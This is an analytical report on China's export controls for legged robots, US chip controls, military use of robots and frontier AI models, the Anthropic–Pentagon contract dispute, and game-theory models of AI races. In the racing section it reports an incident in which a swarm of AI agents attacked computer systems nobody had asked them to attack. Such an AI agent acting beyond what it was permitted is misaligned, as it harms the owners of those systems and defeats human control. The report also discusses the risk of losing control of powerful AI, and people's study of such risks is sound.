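A light robot can need a licence, since meeting one threshold is enough. Unitree's B2, an industrial robot dog, weighs about 60 kg, which is below the weight limit. But by the company's figures it runs at more than 6 metres a second (nearly 22 km/h) and can jump 1.6 metres. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) expects light civilian robots to be unaffected. This is probably right for toys and small research robots, but a 20 kg robot dog that can scramble onto a 30 cm ledge would need a licence.

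A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for one of the controlled robots and it produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. Two hundred newton-metres is about enough to hold 20 kg at the end of a one-metre arm. Such a joint that produces 210 newton-metres is therefore covered only if it weighs less than 2.1 kg.

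The software controls are much wider, because they cover software specially designed for any legged robot, however small or slow. This includes operating systems, simulators, systems that collect data and train models, and platforms that divide work between the robot, nearby computers and the cloud. The controls on know-how also apply to any legged robot. They cover arms, dexterous hands, flexible joints, sensors and ways of combining their signals, navigation, decision-making, interaction with people, and the coordination of groups of robots. They also cover the control of movement and tasks, except for basic research.

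Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's reasons for the controls, which are that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal and that China wants to meet its non-proliferation obligations. The ministry promised to approve applications that meet the requirements and said it had given advance notice to the governments with which it holds regular talks on export controls.

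### Do humanoids need a licence?

Reports disagree about whether China's export licence rule for large legged robots covers humanoids. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) assumes that the weight limit applies to them and reassures buyers that small ones are well below it. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hardware rule excludes two-legged robots altogether.

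The announcement supports Stan. A note under the thresholds excludes one-legged and two-legged robots unless they can join together into a controlled machine. An ordinary humanoid therefore needs no licence for its hardware, even if it weighs 100 kg. Joints designed for it need no licence either, because the joint rule covers only those designed for controlled robots. The rules on software and know-how still apply, because a humanoid is a legged robot.

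The announcement doesn't explicitly exempt software that comes installed on a robot whose export isn't controlled, though a humanoid can't walk without an operating system. It also doesn't mention open-source code, which Chinese robot companies share freely. Humanoid exports will hardly change if officials read the rule loosely, but under a strict reading a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to give foreign researchers the training system for a robot that anyone can buy.

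Investors were also unsure. Shares in Unitree, which depends heavily on foreign customers, fell by as much as 9.2% after the announcement. The hardware rule covers the company's larger robot dogs but not its humanoids. Exporters will also have more paperwork, because they must declare the specifications of any robot that comes close to a threshold. Customs officers can hold the shipment if they doubt the figures.

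The announcement came eleven days after the American rule on rented chips took effect, but Beijing's stated military reason explains the exclusion of humanoids better than retaliation does. A measure meant to hurt American robot makers would surely have covered the humanoid joints they need most, and armies currently have far more use for fast, rugged robot dogs than for humanoids. The controls on training software are harder to explain on military grounds and may be meant to keep Chinese know-how in the country.

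### Slowing a rival, or teaching it to do without

Supporters of the chip controls can point to China's much smaller share of computing power and to complaints about the chip ban from DeepSeek's founder. In November 2026 American senators cited estimates that China's frontier AI was six to nine months behind.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before 2022, a Chinese laboratory had little reason to choose a domestic chip with worse software. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. By December 2026, Huawei was offering computing on its Ascend 950 chips overseas, according to a headline on the page of TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

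Washington offered China Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the ones it had been allowed to buy. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China and didn't know whether Beijing would let the chips in. EconoTimes has since reported that American records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, though some of these may not have been delivered. The weak orders show that the Chinese government is willing to accept slower progress now for more independence later. They aren't good evidence that Chinese companies no longer want Nvidia's chips, since Chinese firms were renting better ones in Malaysia at the same time.

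Both sides can therefore be right over different periods. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese laboratories for several years while giving them a stronger reason to help build a chip industry that will eventually not need Nvidia. Whether the controls benefit the United States depends on when the most important advances in AI come. If they come in the next two or three years, even a six-month delay could matter a great deal. If they take fifteen years, the United States will have given up sales to China and helped create a competitor.

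Japan's experience with rare earths suggests how long independence takes. China cut off most shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China. The Japanese government then financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and paid for research on magnets that need less of the scarcest metals. More than a decade later, Japan still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China. The pressure sped up Japan's search for alternatives, but China kept enough of the market to apply the same pressure again.

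The ban on foreign robots works differently because it withholds access to American customers rather than to a part. It may encourage American companies to make their own joints, but it won't give Chinese companies a reason to develop new abilities. It mainly deprives them of sales and contact with American developers.

### Bargaining chips and lost trust

Export controls can help restraint by limiting who can get dangerous equipment. If Beijing enforces Announcement No. 63, armies and militias abroad will find it harder to buy a fast, long-range Chinese robot dog. The chip controls limit how many companies can train a frontier model, and an agreement would be easier to reach among fewer companies. But neither measure limits the country that imposes it, so China's own army can buy as many robot dogs as before.

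Controls can also give a government something to bargain with. The best example is the truce of 2025, which restarted magnet shipments. But the two sides agreed only to ease restrictions on each other's trade, and neither agreed to build less AI or fewer robots. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. In June the Commerce Department held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, according to Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. When asked in November about the delay in acting against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

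Bargaining with a security measure makes the security rationale for it less credible. If Washington will license a chip in return for a tariff, Beijing has reason to doubt that the chip was ever too dangerous to sell. But a control is useless in a negotiation if Washington won't trade it away on any terms. Officials could avoid some of this difficulty by saying in advance which restrictions they would lift and what they would want in return, such as a limit on training runs that inspectors could check. So far neither government has offered this for its main controls.

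Trust also seems to have suffered, though this damage is harder to measure. Chinese officials have watched the United States restrict chips, then subsidiaries, then rented computing, and they will suspect that an American proposal to cap frontier AI has the same purpose. American officials will want their own factories, whatever Beijing promises, because they have seen a tariff dispute stop the supply of magnets.

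The rule on rented chips may also make China's AI harder to monitor. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia has to know who its customers are and can cut them off. If SemiAnalysis is right that Chinese laboratories will move their training back to China, more of it will happen on computers that no American official can inspect or switch off.

Controls on robot dogs look more promising, because neither country needs to sell them to armed groups to stay competitive. The United States could adopt similar thresholds for its own exports without weakening its position in humanoids or frontier models. Each country would then be restricting its own companies for the same reason, which is closer to shared restraint than anything else in four years of export controls.

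## How are these robots and models entering the armed forces?

In November 2026 El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, shared a video of a robot dog firing a gun into a dark doorway during his army's raids in Haiti. A still in *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* shows an armed man standing beside the robot, but not whether a soldier aimed the gun by remote control or the robot chose its own target. Most of the legal and moral arguments concern only robots that choose their own targets, though people often call both kinds autonomous.

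### Who decides in a strike

An attack has four steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, and firing. Suppose soldiers send an armed robot dog into a building. Its camera picks up something moving behind a table. Software trained on pictures rates the shape 90% likely to be a man with a rifle. Deciding whether to attack takes more than recognizing him, because he may be surrendering, or a child may be standing behind him. If the decision is to shoot, the robot aims and fires.

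Software can do any of these steps. A person is in charge if an operator looks at the picture and orders each shot, even if the robot finds the target and aims. A person is supervising if the robot shoots on its own unless the operator stops it in time. If soldiers switch the robot on and leave it to attack whatever it classifies as an enemy, somebody has chosen the building, but nobody is in charge of the individual shots.

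Navies and air defence units have used supervised weapons for decades, because people are too slow to stop many missiles at once. If twenty missiles flying at 300 metres a second appear 15 km away, they arrive in 50 seconds, which gives an operator two and a half seconds for each. The targets are machines, so mistakes are less likely to kill people, but they still can. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft.

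Picking out fighters among civilians is harder. In a district with 10 fighters and 1,000 civilians, software that recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for them would flag about ten of each, so half of its targets would be wrong. An operator who has to approve each target can catch these errors, but only with enough time and a good enough picture. An operator who gets two seconds per target will probably approve nearly all of them.

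### China's robot wolves and humanoid soldier

Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. Larger armed quadrupeds, which Chinese media call robot wolves, appeared in Beijing's military parade in September 2025. According to The Wire China, the army has also tried using quadrupeds based on Unitree models to carry supplies, do reconnaissance and guard bases, but their combat roles are still limited.

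In early December 2026 state television showed a humanoid made by Norinco, a state-owned arms company, before its planned public debut at the Zhuhai air show. The adult-sized robot wears a helmet and body armour. People's Daily reports that it can crawl, place a demolition charge and work with three robot wolves. The wolves scout, shoot and escort, while the humanoid handles doors, stairs, vehicle hatches and control panels. It comes in versions for combat engineers, chemical defence troops and scouts.

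The humanoid can copy the movements of an operator who wears a control device, and in that mode a person makes every decision. Remote control was also the main feature of an earlier Norinco humanoid, which Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026) describes as a machine for reconnaissance, patrols and hazardous areas. The television report didn't say whether the new robot could also act by itself or how many Norinco had built. The Korean news site iNews24 adds that it is unknown whether any combat unit has one and how the army would use it. The footage is therefore good evidence that Norinco has a working prototype, but no evidence that the army is using it.

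*From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records, which give a better idea of what the army wants. Military institutions are testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and the technology to train them. Reuters found no evidence that any operational unit had an armed humanoid. The army's secrecy weakens that finding, but the finding fits the state of the technology, since humanoids use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

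In one of these studies, from August 2025, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled an attack on an occupied building in which two assault teams share six "combat robots" (humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles) and clear it room by room alongside soldiers. The researchers based the model on equipment they expected to be available within five to ten years. They didn't specify the robots' weapons, their rules for opening fire or what the robots would do if they met a civilian.

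An article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, had gone a little further the month before. It discussed how a robot might get permission to fire on a living target after a human had verified the target. It also treated humanoids as machines that could eventually move from supporting combat to doing much of it.

### The Pentagon buys drones first

The United States is reorganising its forces around unmanned weapons. In July 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The army, navy and other services would each set up a component of it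 (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The command was still a plan in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had just set a timetable for working out the details. Creating a headquarters also doesn't guarantee that new machines will be delivered. Replicator, a Pentagon programme from 2023, promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered hundreds.

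The Pentagon prioritizes aircraft over ground robots in its budget. For fiscal 2026 it requested $9.4 billion for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, about 45 times the $210 million it requested for autonomous ground vehicles. Humanoids get far less. In 2025 the army launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with possible roles ranging from reconnaissance and clearing obstacles to attacks in cities. Baptista puts the money available for follow-on contracts at up to $1.25 million, enough to pay about five engineers for a year.

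Some American robot makers are seeking military customers. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, offers its Phantom humanoid to the armed forces as well as to factories. Ghost Robotics, in Philadelphia, makes quadrupeds, and the air force has used unarmed ones to patrol a base in Florida. In 2021 Ghost Robotics also exhibited a quadruped carrying a rifle made by another company.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

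American forces use frontier models far more than they use humanoids. According to Anthropic's chief executive, the company's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, where staff used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). "Department of War" is the administration's name for the defence department.

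Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

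Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons on principle. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. The company offered to help improve their reliability, but he said the department didn't accept. The department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that this contradicted the department's other threat, because it treated Claude as essential rather than as a danger.

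The department argued that commanders can't depend on software whose maker decides what it will do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

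The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, calling the measures against it "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that she left the department free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic by telling contractors to cut unrelated business with it. On 25 September, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security. It found that the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

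Both sides have a good argument. An elected government, rather than a private company, should decide how its army fights. But "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and Congress hasn't banned fully autonomous weapons. The main American limits are in a departmental policy, which the department can rewrite. Anthropic's contract therefore contained a firmer limit than the government had set for itself, but it bound only one supplier, so the department could easily avoid it by buying from another.

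### Japan's unmanned coast

Japan's armed forces, like the rest of the country, are short of people. In fiscal 2023 they recruited about half as many as they had planned. The defence ministry is therefore building a coastal defence system called SHIELD, which will combine large numbers of drones in the air, on the sea and underwater. The government set aside about 100 billion yen for it in fiscal 2026, equal to roughly a quarter of the first year's public money for Noetra's AI model. It wants the system in place by March 2028 and expects to import many of the first drones.

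SHIELD doesn't need legged robots, so the defence orders Japan has promised its robot industry may go mainly to other machines. Japanese companies could also sell more weapons abroad. Rules from 2014 limited most exports of finished military equipment to five categories: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Japan loosened the rules in 2023 and 2024 for some missiles and a jointly developed fighter, and Takaichi's coalition agreed in October 2025 to abolish the five categories in 2026. Makers of armed drones could then seek export licences much as radar makers can.

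In June 2025 Japan's defence ministry published guidelines for research on equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort each project by risk; a missile whose AI picks out targets, for instance, would be high-risk. They then check high-risk projects against international law and government policy, and refuse any lethal weapon that would operate with no human involvement. A technical review follows, covering whether operators can control the system and who is responsible for it. The guidelines apply at the research stage, so Japan can stop a weapon before anyone has spent much on it, but they don't cover how commanders use weapons.

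### Judgment, control and involvement

All three governments say that people must keep a role in the use of force, though their official texts describe that role in different words. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that people must keep a role in major military decisions.

| Country | Key wording | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No type of weapon outright |
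| China | "human control" | Lethal weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop |
| Japan | "human involvement" (人間の関与) | Fully autonomous lethal weapons without any |

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a looser standard than control, because a commander can exercise it before launch and have no further contact with the weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that the policy also doesn't explain "appropriate". The 2023 revision left the phrase unchanged, and the think tank CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

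Under the policy, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review, which matters for robots that improve with each new AI model. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against machines are exempt from this procedure. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

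China has published no comparable rules for its own army, so the closest texts are its papers for UN talks. In 2018 it listed five features of the weapons it wanted to ban: they are lethal, work without human control throughout a task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of target and circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Readers usually take this to mean that the ban would cover only weapons with all five features, and hardly any army would want such a weapon. In 2022 China added that acceptable autonomous weapons stay under human control and that people can suspend them at any time.

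Suppose a commander orders a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley during the next hour, and jamming cuts the radio link. American policy could allow this after a review, since the commander used judgment in choosing the place, time and type of target. Japan could call those choices human involvement. Under China's definitions, the drone is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it isn't clearly banned either, because it attacks only tanks. All three countries could therefore sign a promise to keep humans involved and still build this drone.

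### How much do walking robots matter?

Walking robots matter much less than drones at present. A drone can fly over rubble and ditches that a walking robot must cross, and a small attack drone costs about $500, so an army could buy more than twenty for the price of one Unitree G1. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million such drones in 2025, when companies worldwide sold perhaps 14,000 humanoids. Ground robots have also been used in the war in Ukraine, mostly to carry supplies and retrieve the wounded.

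The case for humanoids is stronger inside buildings, tunnels and ships. Juo-Min Chou, of a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that a single robot with two hands and two feet could in theory move around, climb and handle objects. But she expects four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots to be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers for simple scouting and transport. Over the next few years, humanoids that can open a hatch or set a charge look more useful for replacing combat engineers than riflemen. Better AI models could have a larger effect than humanoids, because armies can put them into the drones they already have.

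### Why commercial robots are hard to limit

Military and commercial robots share much of their technology, which has moved from military to commercial use and back. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Unitree had based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the US military paid for. The Chinese army then experimented with robot dogs derived from Unitree's. Unitree says it doesn't sell to the army, and in 2022 it joined other robot makers in pledging not to arm general-purpose robots. But a buyer can still resell a robot or fit a gun to it.

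The Wire China reports that China's national humanoid committee includes Unitree and UBTech alongside universities with links to the army. The companies may not want to be involved with weapons, but the committee helps plan the development of technology that both civilian and military laboratories will use. The Chinese government cited military uses such as reconnaissance when it restricted exports of some legged robots.

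Few governments would accept a ban on making capable quadrupeds, because it would hurt factories, rescue teams and researchers in order to stop a small number of buyers. A ban on arming them would barely affect civilian users, but it would apply only after the robots were already in circulation. American policy has the same difficulty, because it doesn't cover unarmed machines. A robot dog can guard an air base for years without a weapons review. If the air force then fits a rifle and lets the robot choose its own targets, it counts as a new autonomous weapon under the policy, even though its legs, cameras and most of its software are unchanged.

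## Why do rivals find restraint hard even when both would gain?

If the American and Chinese armies both kept guns off their robot dogs, each would avoid the cost of an armed fleet, and soldiers on both sides would face one less danger. But each army would also worry that the other was secretly arming its robots. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem that lead to different advice.

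### Two games

In both games, the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is what the result is worth to the United States, and the second is what it is worth to China.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't solve this, because each country does best by breaking its promise.

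The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. If American officials think there is a 60% chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 2.8 to them on average and racing is worth 2.6. If they think the chance is only 40%, holding back is worth 2.2 and racing is worth 2.4, so they race out of fear, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint.

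In a prisoner's dilemma, governments have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that makes cheating worth less than 3. In a stag hunt, they mainly have to convince each other that they will hold back, so talks and openness can be enough.

The usual case for racing to AGI treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue instead that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it adds a lot of risk and makes the rival much more likely to race.

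### How danger changes the game

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if racing puts both countries at enough risk. Suppose that if either country races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster, such as losing control of a powerful AI, that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 60% of 4, or 2.4, which is less than the 3 from holding back together. If the rival races, however, joining in is still better than holding back (1.2 against 0.6). The dilemma remains when the risk is below 25%. At 10%, for example, racing alone is worth 3.6, which is more than the 3 from holding back together.

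If two racers are more dangerous than one, holding back can be the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose the risk is 40% with one racer and 80% with two. If its rival races, a country would get 0.6 by holding back and only 0.4 by racing too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern in a much fuller model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate, and both are in danger whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or pace themselves, and when it is high, they pace themselves. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

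Rivals can therefore disagree about which game they are in. If Washington puts the risk at 10% and Beijing puts it at 40%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will then race too.

People also change their minds about the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 but that he now supported it. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack.

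Many people in the industry seem to agree with him. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary. Their request is consistent with a stag hunt, in which each laboratory would slow down if the others did, but it is weak evidence for one because in a prisoner's dilemma each laboratory would also want its rivals to slow down.

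### Racing to the precipice

The games above offer only two choices, but a developer can also cut its safety work by a little or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. The model has four parts:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
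- The winner's risk of disaster is 1 minus its safety. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.
- Enmity is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus enmity if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. Let *d* be the leader's advantage in capability, *s* the leader's safety level and *e* the enmity between the teams. The follower can either accept defeat or cut its own safety far enough to win.

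If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. Accepting defeat is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*). To win, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and its chance of success is then just below *s* − *d* too. So it will try to win only if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

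The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *d*/*e*, or to 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. If the leader goes above *d*/*e*, the follower will undercut it, and both will keep cutting safety until they return to that level. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain it only briefly.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, by accepting defeat. It would need a safety level below 0.2 to win, so it would gain nothing by trying. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk drops to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would have the same effect as halving enmity.

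Both teams would be better off if they agreed to complete safety. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader relied on the agreement, the follower could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8. Its payoff would then be almost 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it would be tempted to cheat.

No government would announce that it accepted a 60% risk of disaster, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

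The formula may even be optimistic, because it assumes that the follower cuts safety only when it gains from doing so. If the follower cuts safety even when it gains nothing, the leader has to cut its own further to stay ahead. People may well behave this way. In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

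### More teams and more information

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover larger races and teams that know less. If enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they give these average risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
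| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Having more teams then makes the winner more likely to be a very capable one, which doesn't need to take risks.

Surprisingly, the danger is always lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much skill matters.

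Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. In their model, the race goes on over time and each firm can respond to the other. A firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues find that openness can make a race more dangerous, but in their model the teams race only once and have no agreement to enforce. Openness can still be necessary for an agreement that limits the race.

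### How well does the model fit robots and AI?

A model in which rivals compete for a single prize fits commercial robots poorly. Unitree can sell to laboratories while UBTech sells to carmakers and Fanuc to factories. In the model, a disaster ruins everyone, but a robot maker's accident mostly hurts its own customers and reputation. Cutting safety doesn't always help a company win either, since a factory won't reorder a robot that keeps dropping parts.

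Frontier AI fits the model better if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If several laboratories can reach that level within months of one another and all earn money from it, coming second is less bad, and enmity in the model should be lower.

The model also treats each racer as a single team with a single aim. In practice, companies compete for customers and investors while their governments worry about security, so even if Washington and Beijing both wanted to slow down, they would still have to stop their own laboratories from racing one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), studies this race between laboratories in a scenario that begins with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field.

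Three competing laboratories would cover that distance in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. Each laboratory gets the whole advantage of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger. If only one adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. Gan therefore expects that the White House's September accord with the industry won't slow the race, since it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on the laboratories' speed.

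Gan's model also suggests an unexpected benefit of openness. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. Real open-weight releases come later and omit much of the research, so they only partly have this effect.

Neither model fully describes Japan. Its parts makers profit from both rivals' robots, so they would lose from a limit on the number of robots but not from a ceiling on frontier models. Japan would also suffer as much as anyone from an AI disaster, even though it would not have chosen the winner's level of safety. It therefore has reason to support limits on frontier AI even while it profits from the competition in robots.

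Armed robots are in between. An army with better robots may win a battle but doesn't win everything, and a faulty robot endangers that army's own soldiers too. Makers and buyers therefore have more reason to be careful than the model assumes, at least in peacetime.

### Lead first, then negotiate

Some people argue that the United States should build a large lead and then negotiate from strength. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter controls on chips and for action to stop Chinese laboratories from training on American models' answers to copy their abilities. Anthropic believes this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports talks with China on AI safety but expects them to go best when the American advantage is large. It warns that in a close race, companies would skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate.

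The formula of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions. It may also have more time than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes another scenario, in which a follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy, and would need about 12 months to catch up.

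But efforts to increase the lead may also increase enmity. Suppose a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by cutting off its rival's chip supply, and enmity rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as a result. The leader's safety level stays at 0.8, so the larger lead has not improved safety. The rival may also distrust later proposals for limits, as Beijing has reason to after the American chip controls.

A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use some of it for safety work. Amodei is willing to do so, at least in principle. He thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants American companies to coordinate, with government help where the law makes this difficult. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety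 while keeping its export controls. Beijing may find it hard to accept both, especially from the head of a company that benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon be able to deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for instance with cyberattacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may arise, not calling for attacks.

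In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 if it races while its rival holds back, and 3 if both hold back. If the threat of sabotage reduces the 4 to less than 3, neither country gains by racing alone, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Deterrence could therefore help even rivals that don't trust each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict, that such deterrence would be unstable, and that new technology could end it. The instability looks especially hard to solve. A government can detect a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell from outside whether a data centre is training an ordinary model or a dangerous one. If it attacks too early, it may start a conflict over an ordinary model, but if it waits for certainty, the rival may already have finished a dangerous one and copied it elsewhere.

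The threat of sabotage would also do little to limit robots, because their production is spread across many ordinary factories and suppliers rather than concentrated in one vulnerable project. A saboteur would have to damage much of a country's civilian industry, and the other government would probably treat that as an act of war.

### Agree while the sides are level

Others would rather negotiate before either country gets far ahead. Evenly matched rivals give up about as much as each other when they accept the same limit, and neither has to surrender a large lead. An early agreement may also be easier because fewer companies and army units depend on the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument also supports early negotiation, since a country that races before negotiating, to improve its bargaining position, makes its rival more likely to race.

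An agreement would also prevent the most danger when rivals are evenly matched. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if there is any enmity between rivals, the leader's safety precautions fall towards zero as its lead does.

Restraint is hard for closely matched rivals because they have little time to respond if the other side cheats. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would take 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that had halted. Deterring that follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

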